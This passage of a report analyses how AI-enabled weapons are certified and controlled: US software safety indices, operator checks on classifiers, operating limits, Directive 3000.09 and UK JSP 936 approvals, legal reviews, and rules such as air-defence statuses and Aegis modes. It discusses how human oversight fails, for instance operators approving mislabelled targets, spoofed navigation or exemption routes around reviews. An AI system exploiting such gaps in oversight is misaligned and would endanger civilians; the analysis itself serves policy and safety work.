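| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
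| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives a command that someone or something else must complete, or informs a critical decision, with redundant independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

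The names are easy to confuse with those in Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by who picks the target. The standard sorts software by what can step in if it fails. If nobody can stop a fire-and-forget missile after launch, its seeker software probably belongs in category 1, "autonomous", although the missile is semi-autonomous under the directive. Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous under the directive, but its software might fall into category 2 if a sailor has time to halt it.

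The index determines the *level of rigor*, the minimum work that engineers must do to gain confidence in the software:

- **Index 1:** analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.
- **Index 2:** do the same, but without analysing the code.
- **Index 3:** analyse only the requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests.
- **Index 4:** run safety tests.
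- **Index 5:** do no further safety work, once safety engineers have confirmed that none is needed.

A low number means that the programme needs more evidence about the software, not that the software is unacceptable. The standard does not ban software that lacks this evidence. If a programme has not finished the work for index 1, it records a high risk. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for someone to accept the risk.

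### Code analysis and neural networks

One method of analysing code at index 1 is *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which engineers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a line of code might permit firing only if a target is hostile and inside an approved zone. Three tests are enough to check it: a hostile target inside the zone, a hostile target outside it and a non-hostile target inside it. If the weapon fires only in the first test, both conditions work.

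The code of a neural network, the usual kind of learned model for images, contains hardly any such decisions. It mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and much the same code could run a network that recognises tanks or one that recognises tumours. The networks differ in their numbers, which come from training. Engineers could test every line of code and still not know whether the network will mistake a bus for a troop carrier. They can't test every possible image either, because even a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^2466 possible versions.

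In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) found that the early steps of the standard still work for AI, since a function gets the same severity, control category and index whether or not it uses AI. But they judged that engineers would probably be unable to complete the level-of-rigor tasks required for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe at index 1. The three worked at US Navy weapons centres, and the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the safety of the Navy's weapons, funded their research.

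The group explored the problem with a fictional system in which two robots must each deliver a hazardous package to the same person at the same moment. The robots follow satellite navigation until they are close, then a neural network recognises the recipient and steers them in. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The system closely resembles two missiles with image-recognising seekers, except that the robots walk. The group had finished designing the AI functions but was still building them, so its advice comes mainly from analysing designs.

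Under that advice, a function gets one point if developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if they trained it on a sample of the cases it could meet. Any function with at least one point needs extra scrutiny. Developers should then ask whether ordinary code could do the job, and whether a person or conventional equipment could check the result. For catastrophic hazards, the group aims for category 3, which gives index 2 and removes the requirement to analyse the code.

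The group also wrote that the lack of guidance would prevent these systems from being certified. It may not, because the standard lets officials accept a high risk when the work is incomplete. The group's list of interested parties includes a programme manager who is under pressure to meet a military requirement and "accepts safety risk", and a soldier who assumes that the AI is safe and doesn't know that the checks are incomplete.

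### What an independent check has to do

The drone shows how much work it takes to reach category 3. In the simplest version, the drone attacks any vehicle its classifier labels as military, and nobody can call it back. The software is in category 1, and because a mistake could kill people, its index is 1.

If engineers add a link and a button, and an operator has time to abort, the software may move to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard is still 1. The programme must therefore still analyse the code, even though an abort procedure can save lives.

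To reach category 3, the design has to meet several further conditions:

- The classifier can only propose an attack, and something outside it has to complete the command.
- Redundant and independent safeguards cover each defined hazard. A wrong label is one hazard, and an attack on the vehicle next to the intended one is another.
- The information needed for safety comes from more than one source.
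- The system detects faults and reports them, and the safeguards can respond in time.

In a plausible design, a radar would measure the vehicle's size and speed, conventional code would compare the result with the classifier's label, and the firing circuit would stay open if the two disagreed. An operator with a separate view of the area would then have to approve the attack. Engineers can analyse the comparison code line by line. If they used a second neural network to check the first, they would also need evidence that the second one works.

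Adding only the operator would take less work. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, argued that if designers can modify a learned function to involve a person, its criticality falls and nobody has to check the code. They list each task, use colours to rate how well the machine and the person can each perform it, and then work out how the person could observe, predict and direct what the machine does. For the delivery robots, they propose a screen that lets the user take manual control, see the recipient, cancel the delivery and switch from the learned recogniser to a traditional method.

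Whether this earns a lower index depends on what the operator can see. Suppose the drone operator's screen shows only the words "military vehicle" and an approve button. The words are the same for a real troop carrier and for a bus that the classifier has mislabelled. If the operator knows nothing else about the vehicle, then

P(approve | labelled military, is military) = P(approve | labelled military, is civilian)

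The operator can't reject the mistakes without rejecting correct labels at the same rate. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 vehicles as military and is wrong about 50 of them. A cautious operator who rejects one in ten at random will stop 5 mistaken attacks and 95 correct ones. Five per cent of the attacks that go ahead are still mistakes. This operator is a separate person but provides no independent check, so the software doesn't meet the conditions for category 3.

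Displaying the classifier's confidence doesn't solve the problem. An operator could use the score to reject everything below 90 per cent, but software could apply the same rule. The score is also least reliable for inputs unlike the training data, where a second opinion would help most.

Giving the operator the drone's video is better, because a person may recognise a bus that the classifier missed. But fog on the lens affects both the operator and the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 1 civilian vehicle in 100 as military, and the operator approves 1 in 10 of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 comes under attack. If half of the classifier's mistakes happen in fog, and the operator can't see through it and approves them all, but still approves only 1 in 10 of the rest, the rate is about 1 in 180. The operator's review then prevents only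 half as many wrongful attacks, although the operator is just as careful.

An operator therefore needs a second source of information that fails for different reasons than the first, such as another drone's camera or a report from troops nearby, and enough time to consult it. Even then, people miss some errors, and a single operator hardly amounts to a set of redundant safeguards.

Two features of Nagy and Miller's screen, a view of the recipient and a traditional recognition method, could help meet this need by providing evidence that the learned model didn't produce. However, the screen also lets the user change the likelihood of success that the system requires before it selects a recipient. An operator in a hurry could lower that threshold, which would weaken a safeguard.

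The standard is not entirely consistent in how much weight it gives human action as a safeguard. Its optional guidance rates a known software defect by the number of independent safeguards that remain between the defect and a catastrophe. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A "human action" counts as much as an interlock here, even though the standard's order of precedence puts procedures two places below engineered features.

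Moving to index 2 reduces the evidence that the programme must gather about the classifier, on the assumption that other safeguards will catch its mistakes. It doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If the new safeguard is an operator who can only read the label, the programme has dropped the code analysis and gained almost no protection. The analysis that remains at index 2 isn't straightforward either. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards asked what it means to analyse the architecture or design of a network that its developers only partly understand.

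### When the software is right and the attack is wrong

One objection to ranking procedures last is that some wrongful attacks have no engineering fault to remove. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies a tank and the drone hits it as planned, but the crew had climbed out and was trying to surrender. Or suppose the tank stood beside a crowded clinic, and the expected civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military gain. A more accurate classifier would have picked the same tank. The standard would probably not treat such a deliberate attack as a mishap, since it defines a mishap as unintentional.

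The objection is right that a person must weigh civilian lives against a military advantage, because this requires judgement and the relevant facts can change within minutes. For this decision, a human procedure is the main safeguard rather than a last resort.

The procedure still depends on engineering. An operator who calls off an attack because the crew is surrendering needs the same equipment and time as for any other abort. A screen that shows only the label "military vehicle" won't reveal a surrender, just as it won't reveal that the vehicle is a mislabelled bus. Operators may also be running short of time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern.

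The Pentagon has moved some way towards covering such attacks. On 27 September 2023 it issued Change 1, an amendment to the standard. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the amendment was meant to incorporate the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. It added a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths, injuries and damage from military operations, without requiring that they be accidental. The plan also called for safety reviews to consider weapons that people can render safe, abort after launch or set to a smaller explosion. These are design features, but someone still has to decide when to use them.

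### The unfinished revision

Change 1 did not deal with AI. Hales's account of the changes includes nothing about AI, and Green, a Navy safety engineer speaking in a personal capacity, told the same conference in October 2023 that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

The Air Force had tried to fix this earlier. In January 2021 it drafted a full revision, MIL-STD-882F, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". According to Green, the draft brought machine learning into the software assurance process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. It was also meant to have a criticality matrix and index specifically for AI, but both were unfinished.

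The department then considered whether to have its own standard at all, because US law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside government where practical. A joint working group, chartered in September 2021, identified 31 candidates. Only one looked viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix and gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people. In May 2023 the group began listing the gaps in MIL-STD-882E, which it expected to take two to three months.

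DeLuca and Vega (2024), from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the list had reached 62 gaps by October 2024. The group had scheduled six meetings to review them. If it recommended keeping the standard and a senior council agreed, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then plan a revision G. Revision F does not appear to have been published. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version, and a supplement to the safety rules of the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still refers to MIL-STD-882E.

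A new AI index alone would not be enough. The classifier on the drone may work well in a desert and badly in snow, so its risk depends on where a commander sends it. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from a Pentagon information centre, made the related point that engineers have to change how they analyse hazards as the risks from equipment and from operations merge. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a systems engineering research centre, called for applying the same safety and certification rigor to AI as to traditional mission-critical systems, and for new kinds of testing. At index 1 the two demands go together, because engineers need something to replace the code analysis they can't do.

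Nagy has proposed one replacement, a set of guidelines with 14 tasks that cover an AI function's requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. For each task, developers answer questions about the function's safety and reliability. Which tasks the engineers carry out depends on the degree of confidence their programme requires.

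## How testing and approval set the operating limits

A weapon's *operating limits* are the places, times, targets and conditions for which people have tested and approved it. For example, a weapon whose classifier works in the desert but fails in snow can still be safe to use, as long as nobody uses it in snow. Testers find out where the weapon performs well enough, officials approve it for those conditions, and commanders must keep it within them.

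### From trial results to conditions of use

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) calls these limits the *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars. The approved domain is the environment in which the AI has shown acceptable performance. Testers must cover all of it, including its boundaries and realistic rare cases, and must also show that the system behaves safely in conditions outside it. The ministry accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour, even inside the domain.

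Suppose a drone attacks armoured vehicles. A set of invented trials might lead to these limits:

| Condition | What testers tried | What they found | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two models of tank | Reliable on both | Those two models only |
| Weather | Clear skies and light rain | Reliable in both | No snow, fog or heavy rain |
| Terrain | Desert and farmland | Mistook combine harvesters for tanks | Desert only |
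| Countermeasures | Camouflage nets and jamming | Nets hid some tanks; jamming cut the operator's link | No flights near known jammers |

The drone's failure to spot tanks under nets doesn't lead to an operating limit, because a missed tank wastes a flight but doesn't endanger civilians. Its use in snow is limited because nobody tested it in those conditions.

Even these limits may be too generous. If it rained only on the days when testers used the older tank, they have no data on how the drone handles the newer one in rain. Four kinds of target, five kinds of weather, four terrains and three countermeasures make 240 combinations. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone fails less than once in 100 attempts in a single combination, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99^299 is about 0.05. Doing this for every combination would take 71,760 trials, all without a failure.

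Testers simulate many combinations of conditions and assume that similar conditions give similar results. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to collect data on every aspect of a battlefield and doubt that simulations can fully reproduce one. They are most concerned about operations among civilians, where people come and go.

One way to keep operating limits accurate is to tie each one to its evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, proposes organising evidence around explicit "assurance claims". A claim might be that a drone mislabels fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 over desert in daylight. An official can then see which trials support the claim, and a commander planning a night attack can see that those daylight trials don't apply.

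Civilian products need extra trials. Under JSP 936, buyers of civilian robots and autonomous systems must identify how military conditions differ from those the maker had in mind, then test for any loss of performance. For example, the maker of a delivery drone has little reason to test it against deliberate jamming.

### What goes wrong outside the limits

An AI-enabled weapon may give no warning when it crosses an operating limit. A drone tested only over sand still labels every vehicle it detects over snow, and the operator's screen may look the same.

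Some limits are also easy to overlook, such as those that depend on how many civilian vehicles are present. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, ask what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means. Suppose it means that a classifier correctly labels 96 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly labels 4 per cent of civilian ones as military. On a test range with 500 of each, it labels 480 military and 20 civilian vehicles as military, so 4 per cent of its "military" labels are wrong. On a road with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it labels about 10 military and 40 civilian vehicles as military, so about 80 per cent of its "military" labels are wrong.

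The classifier, the weather and the terrain are unchanged, so the approval needs a limit on civilian traffic. Testers could easily leave this limit out because the error rates they measured are still correct.

A weapon can also end up outside its operating limits while staying in the same place, because the enemy changes tactics or the seasons change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. The people who monitor the weapon in the field are then responsible for noticing the problem.

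In other cases, people may use a weapon in a way its maker didn't intend. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. According to Just Security, the manufacturer says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes, and it disputes that the drones were fully autonomous. Outsiders have trouble settling such a dispute because the same drone can fly with or without an operator's control.

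### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09, issued by the US Department of Defense in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 paper in which the US government explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The research service adds that human judgement doesn't require manual control and can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

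A commander who sends a munition to patrol an empty stretch of sea for an hour might meet this standard without approving each target. But the commander makes that judgement before launch and can't correct it later. If the operating limits wrongly include fishing grounds, even a careful commander who relies on them will put fishing crews in danger.

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and, for systems with AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data. In the directive, "minimizing" failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures.

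It is more specific about the operator's interface, which must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's;
- give clear feedback on the system's status;
- provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The directive doesn't specifically require a display of how close the weapon is to an operating limit, although feedback on status could include one.

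Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Major programmes enter formal development at a set acquisition milestone. Other programmes enter it after the preliminary design review, so the first senior review may come after engineers have settled much of the design.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
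|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the system, interface, tactics and training make it possible |
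| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough |
| Time and area of attacks | The design matches the commander's intentions | No separate check |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for its use take it into account | No separate check |
| Law | Preliminary review | Completed review |

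The two missing checks matter because the first review covers a design, and the finished weapon may behave differently. The directive's general policy still requires enough testing to give confidence that attacks will stay within the intended time and area, but the officials who approve fielding don't have to verify this separately.

Approval limits a weapon to particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, and a substantial change to any of these can require a new review. Commanders must then use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing, certification, training and approval. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, described a similar process under the older directive, in which safety reviews feed into rules of engagement and eventually into the tasks that commanders assign.

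The directive relies on training, doctrine and tactics to teach commanders the weapon's limitations. It doesn't require anyone to put all the limits in one document, so a commander may have to piece them together from several manuals.

### Two weapons in the decision chart

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior reviews and includes a flow chart for identifying them. The table applies the flow chart's questions to two imaginary weapons. One is a new AI-controlled gun that defends a crewed destroyer against missiles, watched by a sailor who can stop it. The other is a *loitering munition*, an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target. An operator gives it an area and a model of tank to look for, and it picks and attacks the tanks itself.

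| Question | Ship's gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or will it serve only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No. It is new, and it picks its own targets | No. A model of tank is too broad to count as a target group chosen by an operator |
| Is it operator-supervised, and does it defend a crewed platform or installation by engaging only *materiel* (broadly, equipment) in a time-critical or saturation attack? | Yes | No. It goes out to attack |
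| Is it operator-supervised, and does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels by engaging only materiel? | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming a radar? | Not needed | No. It carries an explosive |
| **Result** | No senior review | Senior review before formal development and before fielding |

The gun still needs tests, a legal review and ordinary acquisition approval. Its programme should also document why the gun is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

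The gun's exemption depends partly on the sailor's ability to intervene. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by how engineers designed it, so the gun qualifies if it has a working stop button and the operator has enough time to press it, even if the crew later leaves the panel unattended. If missiles arrive too fast for anyone to stop a mistaken engagement before it does unacceptable damage, the gun isn't operator-supervised and the exemption no longer applies.

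Small boats would complicate the case because they are equipment but usually have people in them, and the directive doesn't explain how to treat a materiel target with a crew. Phalanx avoids the problem by keeping a person in the loop for boats.

A single change of procedure could exempt the munition from both reviews. If the operator approves each tank and the military doesn't intend any mode in which the munition picks its own targets, it becomes a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the directive, commanders must ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval.

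The chart offers one way around the reviews, and the deputy secretary of defense can also waive them in cases of urgent military need. In 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive, and that update could change the process.

### Legal reviews and their conditions

Lawyers review new weapons as well. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Assaad and Dorsey argue that the Article 36 duty probably binds every state as customary law.

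The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows conditional approval. If a weapon is lawful only in some circumstances, a reviewer can specify those circumstances instead of rejecting the weapon. For example, Conn and colleagues ask whether recognition systems can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering. The law of war forbids attacks on such people, so if trials show that a munition can't recognise them, a reviewer could approve it for use only against unattended radars.

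People have to put the conditions set during testing and approval into practice. Developers might engineer some safety into a munition by removing vehicles and people from its target list. The munition could still hit a radar with a repair crew beside it, so the manual needs a rule that planners check the site before launch and keep the flight short. Instructors have to teach the rule, and commanders have to apply it. JSP 936 requires project teams to communicate any such legal controls clearly to the people concerned, at whatever stage they apply.

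Few states publish their legal reviews, so it is hard to know how often reviewers attach such conditions or how many of these conditions reach the units that use the weapons.

Legal review is harder when a system's effects depend on where and how it is used. Assaad and Dorsey believe that Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, could both in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. They are concerned less with the design of such systems than with how forces use them, especially the speed and volume of the targets they produce. A reviewer who examines only the software can't tell how long officers will spend checking each target.

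Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, so a reviewer could examine the pace of use. That could lead to a condition such as a minimum checking time or a maximum number of targets per officer. Assaad and Dorsey want reviews to cover methods in this way but leave the details to future research.

Operators can start using a system in ways its review didn't cover. Project Maven, a US military programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. A review of the first use doesn't cover the second, even if the software is identical. Civilian software that armed forces adapt for military use raises a similar problem.

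Assaad and Dorsey add that learned models can change after deployment, so one review beforehand may not be enough. This applies to models that keep learning or receive updates. A frozen model doesn't change, but moving it to a new place can also make the earlier review inadequate, as the example of the civilian road shows.

### Tests that include the operator

Before fielding, US officials must verify that the interface, tactics and training have been shown to work with the weapon, so testing the weapon alone is not enough. JSP 936 likewise requires teams to involve users in testing, including after engineers retrain the AI. It also calls for training on rare cases that strain the human-machine team and force it back to manual methods.

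Conn and colleagues offer a way to decide what such tests should examine. They break a weapon down into capabilities, such as navigation or facial recognition, and fill in eleven entries for each, covering what it does, how it works and what could go wrong at each stage, including testing, training and use. A shorter public database would list the known risks of each capability across all weapons. Since testers also have to consider how capabilities interact, the method may catch problems that arise only in combination. For example, a recognition system that is safe on a fixed camera may not be safe on a drone that can follow people for miles.

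Their example is a targeting system that recognises faces, postures or behaviour. They ask whether an uncertain operator still has room for doubt when the system gives a clear result. They also point out that a human decision to attack has to come before the system recognises anyone in the field, which assumes that nothing changes in between. Testers could turn this assumption into a time limit. If scenes in the trials usually stay the same for five minutes but not for twenty, the approval could require a new decision after five minutes.

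The example consists mainly of questions, and Conn and colleagues call their list of categories a starting point. They don't say how to run the trials or what results would be good enough.

One possible trial would plant mistakes among correct target labels and count how many the operators catch. The figures below are invented:

| Drones per operator | Mistaken attacks stopped, out of 50 | Correct attacks stopped, out of 50 |
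|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 3 |
| 4 | 42 | 5 |
| 8 | 21 | 6 |

With eight drones, operators miss more than half of the mistakes. If officials consider the result for four drones acceptable, the approval should limit each operator to four. No test of the classifier would have revealed the need for this limit. Without the last column, the results could be misleading, since an operator who stopped every attack would catch all 50 mistakes.

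Operators probably perform better in the trial than they would in combat. Half of the attacks proposed in the trial are mistakes, so operators expect mistakes and check carefully. Testers can make the trial more realistic by planting fewer mistakes over longer shifts, but they then need many more hours to collect the same number of results.

### How Britain approves military AI

In the UK Ministry of Defence, a system's risk rating determines who must approve it. Under JSP 936, a project team assesses the ethical risks at the start and again after any significant change, combining impact and likelihood into one rating. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent under secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the investment approvals committee. The Army, Navy or another part of the ministry can handle moderate and minor risks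 itself.

Britain's risk rating covers more systems than the US reviews do. Software that recommends targets to an officer doesn't need senior approval under Directive 3000.09 if it isn't an autonomous weapon, but in Britain it needs a rating like other military AI. The imaginary ship's gun would need one too, with no automatic exemption for defending a crewed ship. But the US rule is harder to negotiate, because an autonomous loitering munition needs three senior signatures however safe its developers think it is, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

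JSP 936 also comes closer to setting a standard for acceptable risk. When AI replaces human decisions or older technology, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This comparison is valid only if the AI and what it replaces are assessed under the same conditions. For example, a classifier that is more accurate than tired soldiers in clear weather may be less accurate than they are in fog.

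The British rating has its own weakness, because it measures residual risk on the assumption that safeguards "are in place and working as intended". A munition's risk might be critical without an operator's check and moderate with one. If the team counts on the check, the Army can approve the munition without the under secretary or a minister having to consider the risk. But if operators turn out to approve nearly everything, the risk was critical all along. Trials with operators should therefore come before the rating, so that the team can use the measured rate at which operators catch mistakes. JSP 936 gives special attention to AI that contributes to physical attacks, but referral to the central AI policy unit still depends on the level of risk.

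It is hard to judge from outside how consistently teams apply the ratings. A note issued with JSP 936 described it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence AI teams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the ministry's work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Each part of the ministry now has a senior officer for responsible AI, who checks that suitable procedures exist but doesn't test or certify systems.

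## How rules of use limit what the weapon may do

Approval sets the widest range of conditions in which a force may use a weapon, but commanders usually permit much less. During a ceasefire, for example, a munition approved for attacking tanks in the desert may have no permitted targets.

The US Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon can't apply these rules directly, so people have to turn them into its settings.

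### From the law of war to a setting

The table follows one set of rules down to an imaginary munition that patrols a road and attacks enemy tanks.

| Step | What people write | What can get lost before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Attack only military targets; call off an attack if the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive | The duty to keep checking after launch |
| Rules of engagement | Forces may attack enemy tanks in the eastern sector after positive identification; the brigade commander must approve attacks near civilians | What counts as "near" |
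| Commander's order | Patrol a two-kilometre square on the road from 06:00 to 07:00, while police keep civilians away | The reason for those hours |
| Operator's checklist | Load the square, set the timer to 60 minutes, select two models of tank | Anything without its own line, such as the police closure |
| System mode and settings | Four coordinates, a number of minutes, a target list and "automatic" | |

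By the last step, the munition holds no record that the hours depended on the police. If the police leave early, only an operator who knows the reason for the hours can react, because the checklist alone will show no problem.

People can also change a rule without noticing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US troops carried cards that defined positive identification as "a reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. If an engineer sets a classifier to propose targets at 80 per cent confidence, and the checklist treats every proposal as positively identified, then "reasonable certainty" now means 80 per cent, though no lawyer or commander chose that number.

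Rules of use can change faster than the weapon's settings. CBS News reported in 2025 that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had loosened the rules for air strikes, and he confirmed the report. A delay in updating the settings is more dangerous for civilians when the rules are tightened. If a commander tightens the rules on Monday and nobody edits the settings until Wednesday, the weapon operates for two days with permissions that the commander has withdrawn.

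According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but doesn't yet define an operational standard. A commander may have ninety seconds to act on a target recommendation from an AI system that he or she can't fully audit. Until there is a standard, units that deploy have to write their own checklists, and two units may well interpret the same principle differently.

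### The main kinds of limit

People limit the *target type* by choosing a list of permitted targets, and the software compares what it detects with that list. In some weapons, the sensor also limits the target type. Israel's Harpy drone, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar emitters, so it cannot home in on a bus. But a radar's signal doesn't reveal whether a school is next door, and a person still has to decide where to send the drone.

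To limit the *area* of use, a planner draws a boundary and the munition checks its position against that boundary. This works only if the munition's position reading is accurate. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite navigation signals can lead the munition outside the boundary while its software calculates that it is still inside.

Software can enforce a limit on *duration* with a timer, though people still choose how long it runs and when it starts. Such limits are older than software. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Under a 1996 protocol on land mines, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days. Mines are probably the clearest example of why a weapon needs a time limit, although Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply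 to them.

The *number of engagements* is easy to limit when each munition can explode only once, because the crew can launch fewer of them. It is harder to limit with a swarm. Suppose a commander allows twenty drones to make a total of five attacks, tracked by a shared count. If jamming splits the swarm into two groups before the first attack, each group may make five attacks, or ten in all. Arming only five drones is safer.

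In larger networks, this limit belongs in the software that assigns targets to drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Officials would then normally have to review both the software and the drones.

Limits that protect *civilians and friendly forces* depend mostly on people. Friendly units can carry transponders or report their positions, and Delta, the battlefield management software that Ukraine uses, helps identify friend and foe and keep drones out of each other's way. Civilians don't report their positions to armies. Software can store a list of hospitals and block attacks on them, but a person has to notice that families are sheltering in a warehouse that was empty last week.

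The last kind of limit is the *permitted mode*. When a commander forbids the automatic mode but leaves it in the operator's menu, the limit is procedural, and a tired operator can break it by accident. Engineers can strengthen the limit by removing the mode from the software or locking it behind a second person's key. Suppliers' contracts may also restrict which modes a force can use.

### Air defence: hold, tight and free

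Air defence has the most developed system of rules for automatic weapons, because crews have had to deal with very short warning times for decades. US and allied forces use three *weapon control statuses*, which tell crews what they may fire at:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

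The main difference between tight and free is in how crews treat aircraft they can't identify:

| What the crew sees | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified as hostile, not attacking | Only on a formal order | May fire | May fire |
| Unidentified aircraft that is really an airliner | No | No | May fire, unless another rule protects it |
| Friendly jet with a broken transponder | No | No, unless someone mistakes it for an enemy | May fire, unless another rule protects it |
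| Missile diving at the crew | May fire | May fire | May fire |

The law of war and the rules of engagement apply under any status. A commander may, for instance, order weapons free only in airspace that no airline uses. The status can differ by threat, such as free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft. In US Army practice, a local commander may impose a stricter status than headquarters has ordered, but not a looser one.

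All three statuses allow self-defence, as the last row of the table shows. This is a weakness, because a friendly jet that the system mislabels as an incoming missile is in danger even under weapons hold.

### Modes and preset criteria on Aegis

The control status covers what a crew may fire at, while the system's mode determines whether a person or the software starts the launch. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, described the modes of the Aegis combat system in his book *Army of None* (2018):

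| Mode | What the software does | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks aircraft and missiles | Direct each engagement |
| Semi-automatic | Also works out how to hit the target | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Handles more of the engagement | Still take an action before launch |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that meets preset criteria | Step in to stop it |

The mode names can mislead newcomers, since "Auto SM" does not fire by itself, despite how it sounds. The crew also has a fire inhibit switch, which breaks the launch circuit in every mode.

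Crews choose automatic mode when they expect too little time for anything else. Suppose a missile flying just above the waves comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, it reaches the ship in about 83 seconds, which may be long enough for an officer to look at the track and decide. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 28 seconds, and the ship has to launch its interceptor well before then.

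The preset criteria then have to do the officer's work. Crews write them as *doctrine statements*, which combine facts about a track such as its speed, height and direction. The real values are secret, but an invented statement might tell the system to fire at any track that:

- flies faster than 250 metres per second;
- stays below 100 metres;
- heads towards the ship;
- sends no friendly identification signal.

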